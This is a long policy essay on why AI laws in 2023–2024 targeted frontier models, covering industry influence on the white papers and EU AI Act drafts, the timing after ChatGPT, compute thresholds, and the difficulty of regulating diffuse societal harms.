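The July 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues gave the clearest argument for regulating frontier models, so its authors' employers matter. Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI. A ninth listed Harvard but appears to have done the work while contracting for OpenAI. Half of the six lead authors were company staff. The authors also thanked Jack Clark of Anthropic, among others, for feedback.

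The first page carries a disclaimer that, because the group was so large, listed authors did not necessarily endorse every claim, and that their organisations did not necessarily endorse the paper. At least part of this appears to have been more than a formality, because a year later Sara Hooker, the author from Cohere For AI, publicly criticised compute thresholds.

The explanations for the new laws are harder to separate because they involve some of the same people. Gillian Hadfield, who helped propose the national registry of models, was one of the four authors who listed OpenAI as an affiliation; she also listed her university posts. Her argument for the registry doesn't depend on who paid her, and a registry would have reduced OpenAI's secrecy. Still, the case from measurement did not develop independently of the industry.

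The white paper at least disclosed these connections. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) complains that a later, separate article on AI policy didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to AI businesses. It adds that most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. A government that wanted advice from technical experts with no connection to the industry would have had few to choose from.

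None of this shows that the argument was wrong. The paper said self-regulation probably wouldn't be enough and asked for government powers over the companies that employed some of its authors, which people trying to avoid oversight would be unlikely to do. But industry involvement may have affected the choice of subject. Staff at a frontier laboratory naturally think about frontier models, and they may find the dangers of those models more interesting than those of a biased hiring program.

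### What 17 policy experts thought

Wei, Ezell and two colleagues studied this sort of influence in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. Then they counted how many interviews mentioned each channel of influence.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
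|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, or influencing which problems officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These are counts of what experts believed, so they don't measure how much any channel changed a law. With only 17 interviews, the gap between nine and ten isn't meaningful. But it is notable that agenda-setting tops the list, because a company can do it without writing a clause or threatening a senator. If officials spend their limited time on whether next year's model could help build a weapon, they have less time for this year's products, even when everything the company tells them is true.

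The experts mostly worried that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. They worried less about a licensing system that protected large companies from competition, which is how many critics of Altman's testimony imagined capture.

AlgoSoc says that talk of frontier models drew attention away from well-documented harms, and that Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 left out groups already harmed by AI systems. It also cites Politico's reporting that billionaires, most of them sympathetic to effective altruism, had funded policy fellows inside the Biden and Sunak governments. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement, part of which worries that AI could destroy humanity. If those fellows influenced policy, the influence came from donors who feared the technology. Grouping these donors with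 the companies that sell it hides a disagreement, since some of the donors wanted much stricter rules than the companies did.

### Developers who opposed rules on models

Leading developers' position in Europe conflicts with a simple version of the capture story, which says that they wanted laws aimed at frontier models and got them. In Europe, they had argued for nearly the opposite. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, focused on uses. In September 2022, as lawmakers began to consider duties for general-purpose models, OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Billy Perrigo obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and reported on it in *Time* in June 2023. OpenAI's position in Brussels was therefore close to the one Montgomery later took in Washington.

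This may be consistent with Altman's testimony. GPT-3 was an existing product and the licences he proposed were for future ones, so the company may have believed all along that only much more capable models needed special rules. A less charitable explanation is that OpenAI favoured whichever unit of regulation exempted its current products. In May 2023, about a week after the Senate hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might have to leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he soon said it had no plans to leave.

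The strongest resistance came from governments. In November 2023, with the negotiations almost finished, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had campaigned against strict rules on models. One of Mistral's advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022.

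This is a plausible case of industry influence, but the pressure was against making the model the unit of regulation, and it largely failed. The agreement of December 2023 kept binding duties for general-purpose models and added stricter ones for those with systemic risk. The three governments got part of what they wanted, since a code of practice became one way for developers to show compliance. But the most important surviving law of the period applies to models, even though influential developers and three of the EU's largest members had opposed this.

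Developers split again over SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic wouldn't support the original version and asked for changes in July, then told Governor Newsom in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said California should probably pass it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favour, some of them publicly disagreeing with their employers.

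OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with the view that Altman had wanted regulation to keep out competitors. The bill covered only very expensive models, exempted small developers, and was milder than a licence. The company's preference for federal law may have been sincere, since a patchwork of state laws is a nuisance. But that preference also committed the company to little, because no federal bill was close to passing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, says technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, and have more often exploited existing rules.

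This is strong evidence against the idea that developers designed model-based law to protect their market, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they influenced the agenda. A company can encourage officials to worry about future models and then fight every specific bill about them. If it succeeds at both, it faces no rules for its future models or its current products. Blumenthal had described similar behaviour at the hearing, in industries that favour rules in general and then object to each particular rule.

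### Evidence that could settle it

Drafting records would help more than further arguments about motive. Suppose an early draft of Biden's order had set the threshold at 10^25 operations, which would have covered GPT-4, and a later draft raised it to 10^26 after a meeting with developers. If officials' notes gave the companies' objections as the only reason, that would be good evidence of capture. Cooperation would be the better description if the records showed that independent experts had also advised leaving existing models alone, or that officials had instead started at 10^26 and only asked the companies how to count operations. Early drafts with liability provisions or duties on current products that were later removed would be especially informative.

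Written public comments are another source. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies how such comments bring evidence to regulators. The comments are less useful for the American threshold, because the Commerce Department published its proposed rule for comment almost a year after the order set the provisional figure.

California has the most complete public record, because the legislature publishes each version of a bill. When Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, with backing from advocacy groups including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the bill already used a threshold of 10^26 training operations. In a July letter, Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new state agency division and to focus enforcement on actual harm. The August amendments removed the division and limited most penalties to cases of actual or imminent harm. In this one case,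 a developer visibly softened the duties and the enforcement, but the bill had applied to individual models from the start.

The comparable documents for the executive order are in the Biden administration's archives. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting them in January 2030, although some confidential advice to the president may stay closed until 2037.

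## The case that timing after ChatGPT decided it

Governments can hear an argument for years without acting, then pass a law within months. The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews about American health and transport policy. He concluded that three things develop largely independently: officials come to see a condition as a problem, specialists work on proposals (sometimes long before anyone has a use for them), and elections or changes in public mood make politicians more or less willing to act. A new law becomes likely when all three come together. Kingdon called this a policy window and thought such windows usually close quickly.

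If Kingdon was right, timing affects a law's content as well as when it passes. Officials in a hurry choose from the proposals they already have, and may pick one simply because it is finished. Kingdon therefore paid attention to "policy entrepreneurs", who promote a favourite proposal for years and attach it to whatever problem comes up.

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, apply Kingdon's framework to generative AI and treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event, an event that suddenly draws attention to an issue. Focusing events are often disasters, such as oil spills, but ChatGPT was a popular product. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* points out that the policy window opened before most of the large-scale dangers had appeared. Lawmakers can investigate what caused an oil spill, but in 2023 they were considering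 harms from models that nobody had built yet, so they depended much more on other people's forecasts.

### From a chatbot to two sets of rules

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| March 22 | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
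| May 30 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
| October 30 | President Biden signs his executive order |
| November 1–2 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| December 8 | EU negotiators reach a political agreement on the AI Act |

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, 2024). Politicians could try it themselves, which they couldn't do with a bank's credit-scoring software. The statement on extinction risk from AI then made the most serious fears respectable, because its signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

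The political conditions differed between the EU, the White House and Congress. The EU was already negotiating an AI law and wanted to finish it before the European elections of June 2024. Biden could issue an order without waiting for Congress. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley could point to the same problem and had outlined a law, but they lacked a majority, and their outline never became law. This is roughly what Kingdon's theory predicts when one of its three parts, in this case favorable political conditions, is missing.

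The summit gave governments a shared vocabulary. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the nonbinding Bletchley Declaration. It described particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, by which it mostly meant general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones.

AlgoSoc considers the model the wrong target. It argues that software becomes unsafe when it is so complex that nobody can vouch for what it will do, and that a general-purpose model is an extreme case, so no test or licence could make the model safe. It wants engineers to study each process that uses AI instead, as they do in aviation and nuclear energy. This is a good argument for hospitals, which have staff and procedures to study, but a much weaker one for criminals who use a model to write malware, because safety engineers have no access to the criminals'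 process.

### Why people talked about GPT-4

ChatGPT is a service, and lawmakers could have treated it as one, but OpenAI had named it after the family of models behind it. When the company put GPT-4 into ChatGPT, paying users could see the same chatbot improve because the model had changed. The pause letter then set its limit at GPT-4, and the registry proposal, the White House commitments and the Blumenthal-Hawley outline all used the model as a reference point.

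A product with a version number probably made it easier to think of the model as the thing to regulate, though this is hard to prove. China is a counterexample, because its officials saw the same wave of chatbots but wrote rules in 2023 for services offered to the public.

Polls don't show much demand for laws about models either. The Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38% of 11,004 adults were more concerned than excited. By the summer of 2023, 52% of 11,201 adults were, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, and the 14-point rise is far larger than the sampling error. The public had clearly become more concerned, but Pew asked about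 AI in daily life, so a politician could just as easily have read the result as support for rules on how AI is used as for rules on models.

In an April 2023 YouGov poll of 20,810 American adults, 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race. This concern is closer to the fear behind frontier regulation, though asking about a catastrophe probably makes people more likely to say they worry about it.

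### Which proposals were ready?

American officials had already used computing power as a legal measure. In October 2022, several weeks before ChatGPT's release, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, based partly on how fast the chips could calculate.

That same month, however, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. A proposal organised around uses was therefore also available when ChatGPT was released, and it was more developed than anything the government had published about frontier models. Most of the detailed American proposals on models came later. Altman described his licensing plan to the Senate in May 2023, and the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues and the registry proposal both appeared in July. The thinking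 behind these documents may go back years, but they look more like responses to ChatGPT than plans made before it.

Biden's order cited the Blueprint and also set a threshold for models. Officials adopted both approaches at the same time because the two addressed different harms. Since more than one proposal was available, the idea that officials took whatever was ready can't by itself explain why they chose to regulate models to address catastrophic risks.

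### Advisers and the people who paid them

Some of the people who brought these ideas to Washington had philanthropic funding. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The fellows got their posts through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had helped start with nearly $3 million in 2022. The three senators heading the Democratic leadership's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fellow in Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI.

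In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, emailed a detailed licensing plan to several people and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND had received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month to study risks from advanced AI. A RAND spokesman confirmed the email, said the plan wasn't final, and denied that any funder could influence RAND's analysis.

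Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot, who co-wrote the 2019 essay on structural risk, told Politico that the fellowship had no particular policy goals and didn't select people for their belief in long-term dangers. Open Philanthropy's August 2022 document was more ambiguous, saying that the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity". Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, and replied that the senator made his own decisions.

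The foundation also had ties to the companies, since it had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said that the grant was for safety research and that rules on frontier models would burden rich developers and leave start-ups alone. But Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime. Neither could cite an existing licence for AI models as evidence.

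All this shows that the network had access, but not that it changed a law. A second Politico report, in December 2023, came closer to showing that. It said that RAND had played a key role in Biden's order, including the reporting requirements for powerful models, based on a researcher who knew about the drafting and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. If that is correct, people who already held this view of the problem helped to write the most important American rule of the period. The White House may still have wanted such a rule before it asked them.

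Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Blueprint, feared that Congress would use Kingdon's window on long-term risk instead of the Blueprint's concerns. He told Politico that people in Congress felt they would get "one shot" before members stopped paying attention. His worry was reasonable at the federal level, where Congress passed no law on either. But critics and supporters of the fellowships agreed that the fellowships mattered so much because Congress employed very few people who understood the technology.

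### The EU drafts as a test

The European drafts are better evidence about timing, because many of them are public and ChatGPT appeared partway through the drafting. The Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the Parliament each decide what they want to change, and then all three negotiate. Governments take six-month turns chairing the Council, and the government in the chair, known as the presidency, writes the Council's drafts.

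The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) gives the example that software for screening job applicants could face strict duties, while a spam filter would not. AI with no particular use fit poorly into this scheme. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, says the institute and others raised this problem in a consultation in August 2021. He helped shape the eventual rules, so he has some reason to emphasise how early his organisation was, but the Council's drafts confirm that governments had noticed the problem before the end of that year.

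Their first response was to exempt such systems. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), the Slovenian presidency's draft of November 29, treated a general-purpose system as having no intended purpose, so selling or using one wouldn't trigger any of the Act's requirements. The explanatory text, which appears in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), lists examples such as speech recognition and translation, and none of them suggests that the drafters were thinking about weapons.

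France held the presidency next and reversed the exemption. Its May 13 draft, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), imposed duties on providers of general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes. They would have to manage risks, control the quality of their training data, keep technical documents for ten years, and help companies that built on their systems comply. The duties applied even to pre-trained models that customers would fine-tune. A provider could avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt.

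The governments unanimously adopted a position with clauses of this kind on December 6, 2022. ChatGPT had been public for only six days, far too short a time to have shaped that position. An official draft had already applied rules to developers of general-purpose models six months before anyone could use ChatGPT. Those rules still depended on a model's use, but they now covered how it could be used instead of how it was intended to be used.

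Parliament was still deliberating on its position when ChatGPT arrived, and the Berkman Klein Center (2023), a research centre at Harvard, describes the arrival as a timely opportunity to fill the gap. On June 14, 2023, members voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text that included a new Article 28b on foundation models. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains that the article placed its duties on the providers of these models, not on their users. The article applied to a foundation model regardless of its use and had no compute threshold.

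A small edit elsewhere reflects the same change of approach. The Commission had written that AI could create risks depending on how people applied and used it. The amended text, published as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), added "the level of technological development" as another factor.

### Seven weeks in late 2023

Negotiators now had to combine a Council text about systems that might have high-risk uses with a Parliament text about models. *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a Council of the EU note dated October 17, contains the first compute threshold in this sequence. It proposed basic duties for all foundation models, with stricter ones for "very capable" models and for general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users. It explained that researchers had turned to proxies such as training compute because there were no tools yet for measuring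 the abilities of the most capable models. This explanation is the plainest official support for the argument that lawmakers used compute because they couldn't measure what they cared about.

The note came 13 days before Biden's order, so the EU didn't get the idea of a compute threshold from the published order. But its drafters may well have copied their first figure from it. On November 28, a second note with the same title, the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same number as in the order. It also defined "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, which is almost the wording of the Bletchley Declaration.

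A model could also qualify under that draft by having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so popularity alone would have been enough, whatever the model's abilities.

Eight days later, both parts had changed. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft of December 6, had a threshold of 10^25 and no automatic test based on the number of users. That number remained only as a factor for the Commission to consider when classifying a model itself. The threshold in the October note had been meant for the best models expected in 2024 and 2025, but 10^25 was probably low enough to include GPT-4. During the final negotiations, the EU thus extended the rule from the next generation of models to the current one.

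The reasons changed too. On November 28, systemic risk meant serious harm to the market, national security, public policy, public health or society as a whole. The December draft added a long explanatory passage, based on "international approaches", that listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and models that copy themselves. The passage closely follows a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments had published on the same day as Biden's order. The December 8 agreement kept binding duties at both levels despite objections from France, Germany and Italy.

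### What ChatGPT changed

Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators. Uuk says ChatGPT made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore". The drafts support his main point, since governments had been arguing about general-purpose AI for a year before ChatGPT launched. But the drafts of 2021 and 2022 dealt mostly with a different concern, fairness between companies, especially whether the firm that made a general system or the firm that adapted it should bear the cost of compliance.

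Three additions after ChatGPT made the law fully model-based: duties that apply regardless of how a model is used, a stricter category for the most capable models, and a concern with catastrophe. Without ChatGPT, the EU would probably still have placed duties on the developers of general-purpose AI, but it might well have tied those duties to high-risk uses, as the Council had wanted.

Timing mattered partly because the models had improved. GPT-4 could do far more than any model that was on the market when France wrote its draft, so lawmakers in 2023 had better evidence as well as more attention. Both came with the same product, so the drafts don't show how much each one mattered.

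### Was there a structural proposal to pass?

Officials would have needed a text they could adopt to regulate the race between developers or society's dependence on a few models, and very few existed. Justin, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that structural risks deserve more attention and suggests imitating climate science by measuring particular AI capabilities and projecting their effects. That could become a research programme or a monitoring office, but like many such proposals, it doesn't specify who would have to do what.

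The pause letter came closest to targeting the race itself. It described developers as locked in an "out-of-control race", asked all of them to stop together so that none would lose by stopping alone, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. Yet even this proposal had to specify what developers should stop doing, and it used a model, GPT-4, as the threshold.

In the October note in Brussels, officials also suggested counting how many high-risk applications relied on each model, as an additional way to identify very capable models. Companies would have had to name the underlying model when they registered such an application. The count would have let officials measure a structural problem, that a defect in one model could spread through hospitals, banks and employers at the same time. The draft of November 28 used the number of business users instead.

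## The case that society-wide harms had no addressee

The remaining explanation for the focus on models is that lawmakers can't say whom a law should bind when many actors cause a harm together, whereas every model has an owner. A law against the race between developers, for example, would have had to specify who must do what.

Most lawsuits over an injury involve a responsible party, a causal link, a measurable harm and a remedy. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the driver is responsible, the collision caused the injury, a doctor can describe it, and a court can order the driver's employer to pay. A diffuse harm may lack all four elements. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) describes Western ideas of harm as often tied to one person, one action and one moment. These ideas suit the cyclist's injury better than a slow change in society.

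Regulation needs less proof than a lawsuit. Someone who drives at twice the speed limit breaks the law even if nobody gets hurt, because legislators have already decided that speeding is dangerous. But a regulator still has to know who must obey, what they must do, and how to tell whether they have done it.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named part of this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The person at the top may have known nothing about it, and blaming the whole organisation may excuse individuals who knew a great deal. Thompson preferred to judge each official by their personal contribution.

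The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The causes included programming errors, poor safety engineering and a confusing display, so no one had caused the overdoses alone.

When everyone who contributed to a harm works for one company, the law can usually hold the company responsible and leave it to sort out who did what. This doesn't work when the contributors belong to different organisations, each of which has done something that would be harmless by itself. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases a victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. The victim ends up in agony, but each torturer can truthfully say that his button made no perceptible difference.

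Courts have found ways round some versions of the problem. Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but she couldn't tell which of many manufacturers had made the pills. In 1980, the California Supreme Court allowed her to sue several of them, with each potentially liable in proportion to its market share. The ruling dealt with the missing causal link to a particular company, but Sindell still had an injury to show the court, and the companies had all sold the same drug.

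### Harm to society as a separate kind of harm

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. A biased facial recognition system might lead to discrimination against one Black man, which is an individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to everyone in the affected group. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone shares, including people the system never scans. Here, that interest is living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Similarly, the integrity of the courts matters even to people who never go to court.

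Smuha thinks European law relied too heavily on individuals to enforce their own rights. Someone may not know that an AI system has wronged them, may find the loss too small to be worth a lawsuit, or may have agreed to the practice in exchange for a free service. In each case, the harm to everyone else continues. The philanthropic organisation Luminate's *The Data Delusion* compares this harm to that of carbon emissions, where a neighbour's car and a factory on another continent affect a person more than their own emissions do.

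Smuha finds that responsibility can be spread across many hands at three levels. Several firms may have built parts of one AI system, several people within an organisation may share responsibility for using it, and many organisations may use similar systems at once. At the third level, she considers it virtually impossible to identify the cause of a harm, and there may not be a single cause. The harm also tends to appear much later, and often only because many organisations are doing the same thing.

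She proposed three remedies drawn from environmental law: public oversight with compulsory impact assessments, an agency to monitor how AI affects society, and rights that anyone could use without proving that they had been harmed personally. For example, a public authority that wanted AI to help decide welfare claims would first have to publish an assessment of the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Anyone could comment on it, and could challenge the decision in court if the authority had skipped a step. This avoids much of the problem of many hands, because the authority has to examine the likely harm before anyone has to work out who caused it.

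She was disappointed by the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. It would have banned certain manipulative systems only if they caused physical or psychological harm to a person, and it assessed the risk of each system in isolation, without considering the effect of thousands of organisations using such systems. The final Act moved partway towards her position. It lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to the authorities. For many high-risk systems, it also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. But it did not create the monitoring agency she described.

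Smuha published her proposals more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so lawmakers already had something to draw on. But her most detailed proposals concerned public authorities that use AI, and an assessment by a welfare office would not slow a race between laboratories.

### Who would receive the order?

Suppose two developers are racing to release a model, and each plans six months of safety testing. If both keep to the plan, each earns a profit of 10. If one cuts its testing to six weeks and reaches the market first, it earns 12 and its rival earns 4. If both cut, each earns 7. Cutting pays better whatever the rival does (12 rather than 10, or 7 rather than 4), yet both firms and the public would be better off if neither cut than if both did.

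Ordering one of two competing developers to stop racing would let the other take the market. Ordering both to test their models for at least six months would work better. That order has addressees, and an inspector could check whether they had obeyed. The race is therefore less of a problem for the law than the argument that society-wide harms have no addressee suggests.

A six-month testing requirement would be hard to define, because six months of careless testing may be worth less than six weeks of good testing, and nobody had an agreed measure of the difference. The developers could agree on a standard among themselves, but competition law may forbid rivals to agree to delay their products. The order would also have to specify which models it covers, since a program that sorts photographs shouldn't need six months of testing. A lawmaker who set out to regulate the race would therefore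 need a way to pick out the most capable models, and would probably have arrived at a compute threshold. So a rule triggered by a model may be part of regulating the race rather than an alternative to it.

It is much harder to hold anyone responsible for a gradual loss of trust in evidence. Suppose a newspaper publishes a genuine recording of a minister accepting a bribe. The minister says that AI made it, and half the public believes him. Nobody faked the recording, so there is no forger to prosecute and no developer whose software produced it. The excuse works because people have seen thousands of fakes, made by many people with many different tools. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the advantage that liars gain in this way the "liar's dividend".

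Lawmakers could still usefully require developers to mark the images and recordings their models generate, camera makers to add a signature that proves where a photograph came from, and platforms to display both. But even if every company obeyed, the minister might still get away with it, because some people would be using copies of models with the marking removed. No company would be responsible for the overall level of trust, and a court couldn't restore it by ordering the public to believe a recording. Surveys could track trust, but it also falls when politicians lie or newspapers make mistakes, so they couldn't show how much of the fall was due to AI.

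In Biden's executive order, officials gave duties to companies when they could identify a few, and otherwise mostly asked an agency to study the problem. Developers of the largest models had to report to the government. On synthetic media, the order told the Commerce Department to write a report on ways to label and authenticate content, and then to produce guidance. On jobs, it told the president's economic advisers to report on how AI was affecting the labour market. This difference is good evidence that the lack of an addressee affected the order. The order included no comparable study of the race between developers, and another section encouraged agencies to promote competition in AI.

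### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about. Sixty-eight claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, the study's term for an AI race that leads to unsafe releases.

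Experts rated each risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Experts did this once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new protections, and again assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

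| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new protections | Chance with pragmatic protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

On average, the experts rated the race as severe as the dangers that frontier laws were written to prevent. Saeri and colleagues give only a single range, 14–17%, for the chance of catastrophe without new protections from either competitive dynamics or governance failure, where rules don't keep up with the technology. When asked to choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 21.6% of experts included the loss of a shared sense of reality, which is close to the loss of trust in evidence.

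The percentages are the panelists' opinions and are probably high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and earlier research found that such specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The ranking matters more here than the percentages, but it was made in 2025, so it can't show what lawmakers believed two years earlier.

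In the last column, the experts thought that modest efforts would more than halve the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, a larger proportional drop than for weapons or dangerous capabilities. This counts against the view that the law can't regulate a race. One expert suggested that developers could set up a mutual insurance company, owned by its policyholders, and use it to police one another. Saeri and colleagues interpret the larger drop cautiously, because the experts may have thought the race was easier to fix or that fixes were already under way, and each may have imagined different protections.

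In their discussion, Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards in a model can't resolve structural dynamics such as economies of scale in computing or the mutual reinforcement of commercial and political power. They think competition policy, labour protections and the design of institutions should address these problems. This is a reasonable interpretation of the experts' comments, but the study didn't test it, since it included no question about which protections would work.

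For nearly all 24 risks, the experts gave high responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Users and the wider public were the most vulnerable, but the experts gave them much less responsibility. This counts against the claim that diffuse harms have no addressee. But it is easier to say that developers are responsible for inequality than to specify what a particular developer must do about it by a set date.

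Saeri and colleagues also warn of an "accountability sink", in which many parties share a responsibility, so none really bears it. Competition gives developers a reason to press for weaker rules or to offer voluntary promises instead. Saeri and colleagues cite several sources on how self-regulation may fail, including *Time*'s 2026 report that Anthropic had dropped its main safety pledge.

### Laws that already reach diffuse harm

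The EU's Digital Services Act is the most direct counterexample, because the same institutions adopted it in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's release. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must look for "systemic risks" at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must take reasonable steps against the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for violations.

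The rule works without an agreed way to measure harm to an election or to children's wellbeing. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that gave people points for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok hadn't first assessed the risks, including addiction. It never had to prove that the points had harmed a particular teenager. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme and in August made a binding commitment not to bring it back to the EU.

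The Digital Services Act had a clear list of companies, based on user counts they could be made to publish. AI policy could use this approach only in part. A chatbot's users can be counted, although a chatbot writes its own answers and so fits awkwardly into a law designed for platforms that spread other people's posts. The patients affected by a model inside a hospital's software are much harder to count. Even so, the EU's negotiators had user counts in their drafts of late 2023 and chose to give them a smaller role, so the difficulty of counting people can't be the whole explanation.

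Bank capital rules come closest to a law triggered by an effect on society. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses before depositors lose money. After the crisis of 2008, international regulators added a "countercyclical buffer", which makes banks hold more capital when lending across a whole country is growing dangerously fast. No single bank needs to have done anything wrong. The standard guide compares total credit, as a percentage of the economy, with its long-term trend:

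extra capital = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8, for gaps between 2 and 10 percentage points

The guide suggests no extra capital when credit is less than 2 points above its trend, and the full 2.5% when it is more than 10 points above. At 6 points the result is 1.25%, so a bank with €400 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €5 billion of capital. National authorities can use the formula as a starting point and depart from it.

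A similar rule for AI could require every developer to test for longer if average testing times fell across the industry. But developers had no standard way to report testing, and there was no record of catastrophes to show how much testing was enough. Bank supervisors, by contrast, already had detailed accounts to compare and centuries of banking crises to learn from.

Measurement also matters in more ordinary regulation. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes EU meat inspection, where the danger is to public health and inspectors can look for particular bacteria, such as salmonella. There is no comparable test for whether a democracy has been weakened.

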